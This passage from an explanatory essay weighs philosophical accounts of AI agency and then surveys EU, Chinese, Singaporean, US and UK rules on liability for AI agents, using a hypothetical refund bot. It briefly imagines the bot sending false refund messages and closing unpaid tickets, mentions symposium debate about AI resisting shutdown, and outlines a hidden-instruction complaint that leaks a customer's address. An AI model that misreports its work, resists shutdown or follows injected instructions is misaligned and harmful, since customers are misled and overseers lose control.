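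Other writers require less for agency. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, discusses a definition by Christian List and Philip Pettit, on which an agent represents how things are, has motivational states that specify how things should be, and intervenes when the two don't match. Their own example is a simple robot. Dai finds it reasonable to say that a capable LLM qualifies too, with its weights and internal activity as the representations and its prompt and fine-tuning as the source of motivation. D also fits the definition, since it has an order record, an instruction to settle complaints and a refund tool. At the symposium, the ethicist Dominic Martin proposed much the same conditions and suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume.

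Someone who shares Dennett's interpretivist view of belief could say that D believes the refund tool is down and wants the customer paid, provided that D behaves accordingly across many varied tests. If, for example, D treats the customer as owed $30 when the complaint is polite but owed nothing when the same complaint is rude, then ascribing a belief about the debt is a poor way to predict D's behaviour, and the interpretivist should withdraw the claim that D has that belief.

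Hattiangadi is right that fluent text alone is poor evidence of belief, but learning patterns in text may also have given a model states that function as beliefs. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake, as when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Symons and Abumusab (2024) say in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that this avoids the question by denying that human agency is special.

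It helps to ask people on either side what finding would change their minds. Suppose researchers found a state in D's model that tracked whether the customer had been paid, and D's choices changed appropriately whenever the researchers altered that state. Someone who still denied that D had beliefs would need a reason beyond how D functions.

### Commitment and authorship

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Together these make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires. Keshet argues that systems built like today's LLMs lack both, so they aren't proper subjects of moral responsibility.

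A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has only malfunctioned, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Similarly, a person can recognise having broken a promise. A model may write in one conversation that people should keep promises and in another that breaking one is fine, and Keshet holds that it cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

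The title refers to sampling, in which software picks each token at random using the model's probabilities. D can therefore give different replies to identical complaints, but Keshet argues that this variation is no more a choice than the roll of a weighted die. That seems right, but it supports the critic's case less than it may appear to. A developer can turn the randomness off so that the software always takes the most probable token, and nobody would think that D had gained or lost agency. If anything in D amounts to choosing, it happens in the computation that sets the probabilities.

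Keshet's case about that computation is weaker. Keshet describes training as learning to predict human text and says that sampling plays no part in it. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on outputs it has sampled. Keshet also replies to functionalism that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but this is an objection to behaviourism, not to an account based on the roles of internal states. Finally, it is hard to see what test of D could count for or against intrinsic intentionality.

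In any case, the argument is mainly about responsibility. Cats don't make promises, and few people would conclude that a cat never does anything.

### A history of one's own

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They define an agent as a system that some things are "up to", and cats are a model case. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment. Its actions change all three. An agent also forms new goals while pursuing its original ones, as when a capuchin monkey learns to crack food open with a stone and starts trying the stone on other objects.

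Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider whether two systems from 2023 are agents. Coscientist, an LLM connected to web search, technical documentation, a code runner and laboratory equipment, carried out real chemical reactions from a short instruction. They don't count it as an agent, because its set of tools was fixed and it started each task with no record of earlier ones. The second system was a simulated town whose characters each ran on an LLM and kept a growing record of what had happened to them. The town's developers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. It invited nine others, three of them invited more, and the guests changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents inside their simulation. A system that combined Coscientist's tools with the characters' memory, and could also learn or write new tools,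 would deserve serious consideration as an agent in the real world.

D falls short if the shop deletes its record after every complaint. It would come much closer if the shop let it keep notes between cases and write its own tools.

This account and the one based on self-maintenance can give opposite results. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't an agent, because its reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is rather than on its individual experience. On their account, the bacterium that Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a textbook agent isn't one, while a version of D with a good memory might be. Because the two accounts apply different tests, "D is not a real agent" means very little until the speaker adds which account it refers to.

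Symons and Abumusab would drop thresholds and study separate aspects and degrees of agency, since an artefact can have some of these without human capacities or moral standing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil answer that the line between agents and non-agents matters because we rely on machines but may trust agents. Their own example, in which an owner stops leaving mugs on the table because the cat likes pushing things off surfaces, counts against this. Knowing that something is an agent changes what we expect from it but doesn't make it trustworthy.

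### Profiles and levels

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, replace the threshold with seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (giving values to the available actions), decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They call these a "functional kind" because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency. A grain of sand in the current could follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain is organised to reach a destination.

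On this account, LLM-based agents have fairly high agency profiles. They form plans and subgoals, though people mostly set the final goal. Chai and Railton add that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, so a chatbot's "supportiveness" is only a shallow simulation. Their definition of agency doesn't require any of those three.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to grant some systems a degree of agency, because the consequences of a system's actions come to shape what it does. At the IVADO symposium, the researcher Clémence Bergerot proposed nearly the same three conditions as Barandiaran and Almendros but reached a less strict conclusion. Bergerot finds rudimentary forms of identity, influence on the environment and normativity in systems that learn from reward, although designers set the reward and the boundary between system and environment. Much of the difference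 comes from whether one treats the conditions as all-or-nothing or as matters of degree.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, divided agency into three levels. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mainly with adult humans, adds the ability to examine one's own beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. If D passed the shop's tests with blocked payment tools, the shop would have good evidence that D has minimal agency. Whether D has intentional agency depends on how the dispute about beliefs is resolved. A paragraph in which D criticises its own plan would be evidence of rational agency only if the criticism changed what D went on to pursue.

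These schemes don't refute a critic who holds that agency requires self-maintenance, because no score for function, however high, would amount to self-maintenance. But they do give the critic reason to explain which decision depends on it. Tegan Maharaj, who studies AI safety, told the symposium that many questions of safety and governance don't depend on consciousness, for example. A shop deciding on a refund limit doesn't need to settle such questions either.

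### Agency as something people attribute

All of these accounts treat agency as a property that a system has or lacks. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* instead treats it as something people attribute to one another, and holds that it makes no sense apart from accountability, meaning whom we praise, blame and expect to give reasons.

Timaite and Castelle draw part of their evidence from anthropology. Some languages, including Samoan, can grammatically mark who counts as the active party in an event, so researchers can observe who is marked this way and in which situations. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and conclude that talk of AI models with "increasing agency" is nonsensical. They also examined definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that almost all covered control over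 behaviour but left out accountability.

To test whether we really treat an AI system as an agent, Timaite and Castelle ask whether we would blame it for a failure, accept its explanation as an answer, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system is an agent in name only. They make an ironic exception for researchers who study deception by AI models, for whom the model is an agent because they already treat it as someone with obligations. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies could profit from the same habit by "agency washing", which means presenting a product as an actor so that the product gets blamed for its failures.

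The view explains accountability well. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate, and no measurement of a car could settle by itself who must answer for a crash. The view works less well as an account of agency in general, because it can't explain how people can be wrong about what is an agent. People who see moving shapes on a screen as agents are mistaken, which would be impossible if agency were only a matter of attribution. A castaway who builds a shelter is also acting as an agent, even if nobody will ever praise or blame them. And California's officials probably looked at how the cars drove. If so, their attribution depended on properties of the cars. Someone persuaded by Timaite and Castelle can keep all the measurements of D's independence and call them something other than agency.

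Judgments about whether something is a real agent can also affect how we treat people. At the symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel described "agentic distrust": as AI systems become harder to tell from people, we may begin to suspect that whoever we are talking to isn't a genuine agent. A customer who assumes that every reply comes from D may be rude to an employee who wrote one.

### Does it matter that the goals come from outside?

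Critics often say that an AI system can't be a real agent because its goals came from someone else. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued at the symposium that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems pursue goals that people assign them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose in themselves, and artefacts, which get their purposes from their makers.

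Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. Nobody chooses their hunger or the values they grow up with, so if a goal didn't count because it came from outside, there would be no agents.

Critics can strengthen the objection by asking whether a system can change the goals it was given. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family shop can decide at thirty that she would rather teach. This ability is called goal autonomy, and D shows little sign of it. D can switch from the refund tool to a bank transfer, but that changes only the means, and the shop would treat a change in D's goal as a fault. Chai and Railton point out that nothing in the idea of agency requires final goals to stay fixed, and that natural agents revise theirs. The limited goal autonomy of systems like D may therefore reflect how companies build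 them rather than a limit on what AI can be.

A system can also have a goal that nobody chose. Suppose D keeps closing unpaid tickets under every version of its instructions because its training happened to favour closed cases. The shop didn't assign that goal, and the developer didn't intend it. But it would be odd to call it D's *own* goal in the sense that teaching is the woman's, because D never weighed it against anything. A salesperson who shows that D pursues something nobody asked for has shown that the developer lacks control over D, not that D has goal autonomy.

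So it is a poor argument by itself to say that D's goals came from outside. A better argument is that D can't question or give up its goals, which the shop can partly test. A critic who says that nothing *matters* to D is appealing to a different condition, normativity.

### Do memory and learning make a system an individual?

Barandiaran and Almendros write that an LLM is not the product of its own activity and is not even directly affected by it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers can answer this by giving D a memory that lasts from one complaint to the next, or by training its model on the results of its own actions.

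Both weaken the claim that D's activity has no lasting effect on D. If D's notes from March change how it handles a complaint in June, its past affects it in an ordinary sense. If the developer trains the model on thousands of D's own refund cases, the model's weights are partly a product of what D did. Barandiaran and Almendros describe training of this kind, including methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and then learns from the revisions. But their claim that nothing leaves a trace is about a model whose training has finished. The line between training and use is becoming less clear, since Chai and Railton report on techniques that continue to adjust a model while it works on a task.

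The harder question is whether such a system would sustain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an identity can rest on habits as well as on metabolism. For example, a philosopher's habits of reading and arguing make up a way of life, and practicing those habits sustains it. One could describe D similarly if each case it handled made it more likely to handle the next one the same way.

D stops resembling a bacterium or a habit when it is switched off. A bacterium that does nothing for long enough dies, and a habit that nobody practises fades, but D can be switched off for a month and come back exactly as it was. The developer also decides when training happens and which cases count, and the shop can delete the notes. Memory and training therefore strengthen D's claim to be an agent a great deal on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, but only a little on this one.

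A developer could go further and make D earn the money for its own computing, with its power cut off when the account is empty. D would then have to act to keep running, and some outcomes would be bad for its survival. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that D still wouldn't produce its own parts. But anyone who thinks it absurd that having to pay an electricity bill could bring D closer to being an agent has a reason to doubt that self-maintenance is what matters.

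Resistance to shutdown is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. When audience members at the symposium raised it, some participants saw a possible sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing desires to a system. Resisting one instruction is also very different from continuously producing and repairing oneself.

### Answering the salesperson and the critic

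The table sets the accounts against two cases. Some of the entries for the bacterium are inferences, since not every author discusses one.

| Account | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | D, with no memory between complaints | What could change the verdict on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Agent | Not an agent | Having to act to keep itself in existence |
| Hattiangadi | Probably not an agent | Not an agent | Evidence of real beliefs and intentions |
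| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not an agent | Not yet an agent | A lasting history, new tools and new goals |
| Chai and Railton | Low profile | Higher profile | More learning or autonomy would raise it |
| Timaite and Castelle | Depends on who is judging | An agent in name only | People consistently holding it to account |

If the salesperson's "true autonomous agent" means that D works without approval, the claim is functional and the logs support it. If it means that D sets its own goals, the claim is false. The critic's claim that D doesn't do anything is also false on a functional reading, because money leaves the shop's account. The critic's claim that nothing matters to D is stronger, because it is backed by a detailed theory.

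A system can do damage even if it is not a real agent. At the symposium, Barandiaran suggested calling current AI "intelligence without agency", and Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss LLMs as stupid machines tend to overlook what the models can do. D can empty the refund budget without being an agent in their sense. Martin advised starting with the practical question, such as who is responsible or what needs controlling, and leaving the metaphysics until something depends on it.

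### From agency to responsibility and moral status

Semler imagines that Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did something wrong depends on what Tommy is. A gust of wind doesn't act at all, and a giraffe acts but isn't accused of wrongdoing, whereas we may well blame an adult human. Moral agency, the capacity to be a source of moral action, therefore requires more than agency.

Semler distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame for them. Dai explains that List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. Dai doubts that AI systems have this control, since representing one action as better doesn't give a system the power to perform it. In C, for example,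 the model may output that the customer deserves a refund, but an employee can still refuse to pay it.

Moral status, or moral patiency, is a separate matter. A moral patient counts for its own sake, so we can wrong it. Newborn babies are moral patients but can't yet act morally. Conversely, Semler argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious, which would allow for an artificial moral agent that feels nothing. At the symposium, the AI ethicist Patricia Gautrin also defended the view that moral decision-making doesn't require experience, while noting that philosophers who tie agency to experience would exclude even very sophisticated AI. Sebo linked moral status and responsibility more closely to intentional and rational agency than to minimal agency.

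| Tempting inference | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| It acts, so it can do wrong. | A giraffe that knocks down a house |
| It did wrong, so it deserves blame. | A small child who hits a playmate, on many views |
| It is an agent, so we can wrong it. | The simple robot that meets List and Pettit's definition |
| We can wrong it, so it is a moral agent. | A newborn baby |
| It isn't responsible, so nobody is. | A shop that lets D send false messages |

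The last inference is probably the most tempting for a company. Keshet, who denies that LLMs can be responsible for anything, concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Legal responsibility follows its own rules, but morally, if D tells a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't, the shop owes that customer an apology and $30, whether or not D is a real agent.

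## Writing and applying rules for AI agents

A court can order the shop to pay the customer $30 without deciding whether D is a real agent. But it must decide which rules apply to D, and that depends on their wording. A drafter can define AI agents as a class, rely on a broader category that already includes them, or regulate particular actions regardless of what performs them.

### Agents as a class of their own

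In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy document, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the document defines agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". D seems to have all five capabilities. It reads the complaint, keeps a record of the case, chooses the next step, writes to the customer and makes the payment. B probably lacks autonomous decision-making, because its script fixes the steps.

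The definition sets no minimum for any of the five, so it is hard to judge whether a system has enough memory. If the shop deletes D's record after every complaint, D's memory covers only the current case, and two officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains that the Opinions single out agents because their high autonomy and elevated permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Opinions are also meant to promote agents, and the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes plans for common protocols and for platforms where agents could register and receive digital identities. A loose definition does little harm when it is only used to determine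 whose products get help with standards, but it would matter much more if a regulator used it to order recalls.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, also treats agents as a class. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes the framework as covering AI agents that plan, reason and act by themselves in pursuit of a user's objectives. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys such agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them.

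Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four areas: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. For D, this might mean a $30 limit on refunds, a named manager, a payment tool that rejects larger refunds, and clear information for staff about what D can do. C is a borderline case under the definition because its model plans independently but can't pay anyone without an employee. Following the advice for C too would do the shop no harm.

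### Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term for different kinds of software, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for those two categories therefore apply to agents.

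Article 3(1) defines an AI system. The table takes its elements in order and applies them to D.

| Element | What it requires | D |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software | The model and harness run on computers. |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people, with no fixed amount | D works through a complaint without staff. |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional | D changes course after a tool result. |
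| "explicit or implicit objectives" | An objective, whoever set it | D's instructions say to settle complaints. |
| "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs | More than carrying out rules that people wrote in full | The model works out what to write and which tool to request. |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | At least one kind of output | D produces messages and refund decisions. |
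| Outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" | A possible effect on something else | Money leaves the shop's account. |

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) also conclude that an AI agent satisfies every element. They read "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from systems that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones, so C qualifies as easily as D.

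A and B qualify too, because each uses a language model to work out a reply. The inference element excludes most ordinary software. The Act's introductory text says that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which leaves out a simple thermostat and a normal payroll program. Franklin and Graesser's definition, by contrast, includes the thermostat and excludes A. None of the elements refers to beliefs or experience, and "infers" describes how a system gets from input to output.

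All four set-ups fall under Article 3(1), so the shop learns little from knowing that D does. The shop's duties depend on further conditions, such as whether the system talks to people or helps decide who gets credit.

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model's developer has duties for the model and the agent's provider has duties for the system. The model's autonomy and use of tools can also affect whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. If it does, the developer has to manage risks that include agentic use. The Act can therefore impose duties because of agent-like features without using the word "agent". The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and may develop further strategies.

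### Starting from the system's actions

Nannini and colleagues think that providers should start by listing every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person, rather than by asking whether their product is an "agent". Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but the legal duties depend on the field the agent works in, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect.

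The paper does this for nine kinds of agent. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and processes refunds mainly creates transparency and data protection duties. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the Act, even though it could run on the same model and harness. The customer-service agent could also become high-risk if it became part of credit or insurance decisions.

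D's inventory would be short: it reads order records, writes to customers, pays refunds and closes tickets. The inventory is still more useful than the label, because it shows the shop that each action may need its own control. Nannini and colleagues want limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the model. The shop could meet this demand with a payment tool that rejects any refund above $30, but not by just telling D in its instructions not to pay more.

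The inventory also has to be updated when a system's behaviour changes. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" of a system can require a new assessment. If D kept notes on its cases and gradually became stricter about refunds, the shop would have to ask whether it was still running the system it had assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

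Their method finds duties under existing law, so it still depends on categories such as "AI system". UK financial regulation comes closer to a pure action rule. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. As Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains, technology companies could come under financial regulation if their products arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. This does not appear to depend on whether the product runs tools in a loop.

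Action rules only work if whoever writes them foresees the relevant actions. If the shop gave D a tool for issuing store credit, a rule about "refunds" would not cover its use. A rule about "any transfer of value" would, but it would also cover every monthly standing order at the bank.

### Which texts bind, and what they are for

The same phrase can have different consequences depending on the document it appears in. NIST's working description of agents as systems capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that affect the real world comes from a request for information. NIST asked for comments on security problems that arise when a model's output controls other software, such as hostile instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The description only had to define the topic for commenters. Their comments will inform voluntary guidelines, and NIST's separate initiative on agent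 standards also relies on industry-led standards.

| Text | Main purpose | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | To promote agents and set limits on them | It is a policy document; enforcement depends on other laws and on regulators. |
| Singapore's framework | To advise organisations that deploy agents | No, though they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. |
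| EU AI Act | To regulate AI systems and models according to risk | Yes, with duties starting on different dates. |
| Nannini and colleagues | To help providers find their duties under EU law | No, it is a research paper. |
| NIST's request for information | To collect evidence on agent security | No. |

A voluntary text can still matter in practice. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance with recommended measures. But a shop that promised a business partner to follow it, for example, would have a contractual duty to do so.

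Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) reports law professor Larry Catá Backer's comparison of thirteen instruments for governing agentic AI. They share words such as "autonomy", "oversight" and "accountability", but Backer thinks the common vocabulary hides different aims. The EU mainly aims to protect fundamental rights, Singapore to protect market integrity, and China to modernise under the direction of the party and state. A company that borrows a definition from one of these texts should therefore check what purpose it was written to serve.

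The US Congress may also regulate agents that serve consumers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill that would create a federal framework for them.

### The "electronic agent" of 1999

American lawmakers dealt with unattended software long before language models could use tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual".

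Suppose a customer's shopping program orders a kettle and the shop's software accepts the order. Under UETA, the two programs can form a contract between the customer and the shop even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results.

UETA also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with such programs. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 may be able to cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

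This definition depends on whether a human reviews the action, not on what selects the next step. B's automatic replies and D's refunds both fit it. C's messages fit too, but its refunds probably don't, because an employee reviews each one. The drafters anticipated that AI might produce programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

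But UETA covers only transactions that the parties have agreed to conduct electronically. It establishes that a contract can be valid even if no person was watching when it was formed. It leaves most questions about the contract's terms, and about harm outside the transaction, to other law.

Several states have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which is the capacity to have rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024. These laws are compatible with UETA because D can commit the shop to a contract without having rights or duties itself.

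Banning legal personhood for AI systems does not require a theory of mind either. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks a company feels anything, and a legislature can deny an AI system that status whatever the system turns out to be. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. That is a claim about what these systems are, and a ban on personhood works just as well without it.

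### Would legal personhood help?

Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* notes that if an AI system were a legal person, an injured party would know whom to sue. However, the people behind the system might escape liability too easily, and the system has no money to pay damages. The law firm finds it more promising to require those who deploy certain high-risk systems to buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund.

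Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, the law has given legal personality to non-human things, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case it has worked through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act in practice but has no legal status. Sometimes nobody can identify a human responsible for it, and giving it legal status would not solve that problem.

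Arbel and colleagues, who suggested counting agents by their goals, propose a compromise called an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so a victim could sue it and collect damages from its assets. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, which would make each company behave as one coherent agent. That prediction depends on AI systems responding to incentives much as a rational owner would, and there is little evidence so far about how they would behave in that position. The states' bans might not prevent an A-corp, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

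*The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose without granting the system personhood, consciousness or moral standing. If a rule on deception required intent, for instance, a court might look at whether D sent a false message after receiving three error reports. A judge who used "intention" in this functional sense should say so clearly, so that nobody later cites the case as proof that D has a mind.

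### Who answers for an agent's acts

Regulators in several countries have answered that businesses do, under existing laws. On 30 October 2026, four UK regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom issued it through their joint forum, the DRCF. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as an outline of how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms.

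The CMA (2026) applied this approach when Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. It wrote that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product, and that a supplier's terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the regulator. Suppliers must also let people easily control how much an agent can do by itself, so they have to explain its operational autonomy.

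D works for the shop, so it isn't a personal agent, but consumer law covers it too. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA expects traders to have people regularly review how their agents handle refunds and complaints. C's approval step would not meet this expectation by itself, because the employee sees the refunds C requests but not the complaints it turns down.

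New Zealand's Commerce Commission gave an example very close to D in its November guidance. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), if a chatbot promises a refund policy the business doesn't offer, the business can be responsible under the Fair Trading Act. This also applies to tools bought from an outside provider.

A Canadian tribunal had already decided a similar case. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The claim was small and other courts don't have to follow the decision, but it shows that a tribunal may not need to know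 much about the software to decide who is responsible.

### What agency law can lend

Under agency law, a human employee who makes an unauthorised promise can sometimes bind the employer. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the current American restatement of that law, thinks it is a mistake to apply it to software like D. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) explains her reasons. Software, however complex, is not a person and cannot consent. It also owns nothing, so it couldn't pay for the losses it caused, whereas a human agent may have to.

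DeMott would still borrow some of the doctrine. Under apparent authority, a business is bound when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that somebody has power to act for it. If the shop presents "Robin" as its refunds adviser, it could hardly avoid Robin's promises by pointing to an instruction, which customers can't see, that limits refunds to $30.

Mik doubts that courts need the doctrine of apparent authority here. If D is the shop's tool, the shop is responsible anyway. The doctrine also assumes that the customer sees both a principal and an agent, whereas many customers see a bot as simply part of the shop. Mik seems right about an ordinary support chat. The doctrine might be more useful where the software has its own name and role, or where one company's agent appears on another company's website.

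Applying the rule of imputed knowledge to AI agents would be riskier. The law often treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows about matters within the agent's duties. Under this rule, the shop in D would count as knowing that the refund had failed, because the harness had sent the model three error reports. DeMott suggests that such a rule could simplify litigation. Mik replies that it was made for human minds and that it is hard to extract what a model's weights contain. But a court could find error reports in a log without examining the weights. A sensible version of the rule could cover the records that a business keeps and exclude whatever its model might have inferred.

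Agency law is also useful for identifying problems, even where its remedies fail. The published version of *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to describe how an AI agent may know more than its user, have wide discretion and serve someone else's interests. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly and on a huge scale. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about control through software. They argue that the way modern programs divide work between clients and servers can restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one. For example, a bank's server can reject a payment no matter how persuasive the reasons in D's output are.

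But such a refusal does not address divided loyalty. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for "shadow principals", who covertly influence an agent. An example is the shopping agent that overpays because its operator has a deal with the seller. Lee wants to adapt agency law to such cases rather than abandon it.

### The gap around model developers

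Rules that make the business responsible work well when the business is at fault and can pay, but less well when the cause lies in the model. Suppose D closes unpaid tickets because of how another company trained D's model. The customer can claim $30 from the shop, but the shop may have signed terms that limit what it can recover from the developer. A person outside that contract may have no obvious claim against the developer. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts think existing law may not cover agents that go rogue.

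A hacked system can leave a victim with nobody they can successfully sue. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises Adrian McCullagh's article on this problem. Suppose a criminal sends D a complaint containing hidden instructions and obtains another customer's address. Developers and deployers are normally liable only if their own conduct, such as weak security, contributed to the risk. Even then, the criminal's intervention can break the chain of causation. McCullagh suggests that legislators consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, or compulsory insurance.

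Europe has moved partly in that direction. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would be relevant if D told a customer that a cracked kettle was safe and the kettle then burned them. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help with an unpaid refund. The EU had also planned an AI liability directive but withdrew the proposal, according to an article on AIhub.

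A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, proposes shifting responsibility to developers as an agent's autonomy rises and the user's control falls. It compares this with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer at certain levels of autonomy. The comparison suits a sealed product that the buyer can't adjust, but it fits D poorly because the shop removed the approval step and the developer may not know it did.

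A better question is who controlled the feature that caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points to factors that American courts already use in negligence and similar cases: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability, and deviation from the task. In the closed-ticket case, the shop authorised D to close tickets and could have restored the approval step. If the shop's tests had shown that D tends to close unpaid cases, the shop could have foreseen the harm. If the developer alone had seen this in testing and kept quiet, the same factors would count against the developer.

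Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a proposal that likewise treats AI systems as neither persons nor "mere tools". A human or a company would always be liable, but the kind of liability would depend on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is. Ordinary fault-based liability might be enough for C, while a system that nobody supervises or can predict might warrant strict liability or a ban.

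### Set-ups C and D under the EU and Chinese texts

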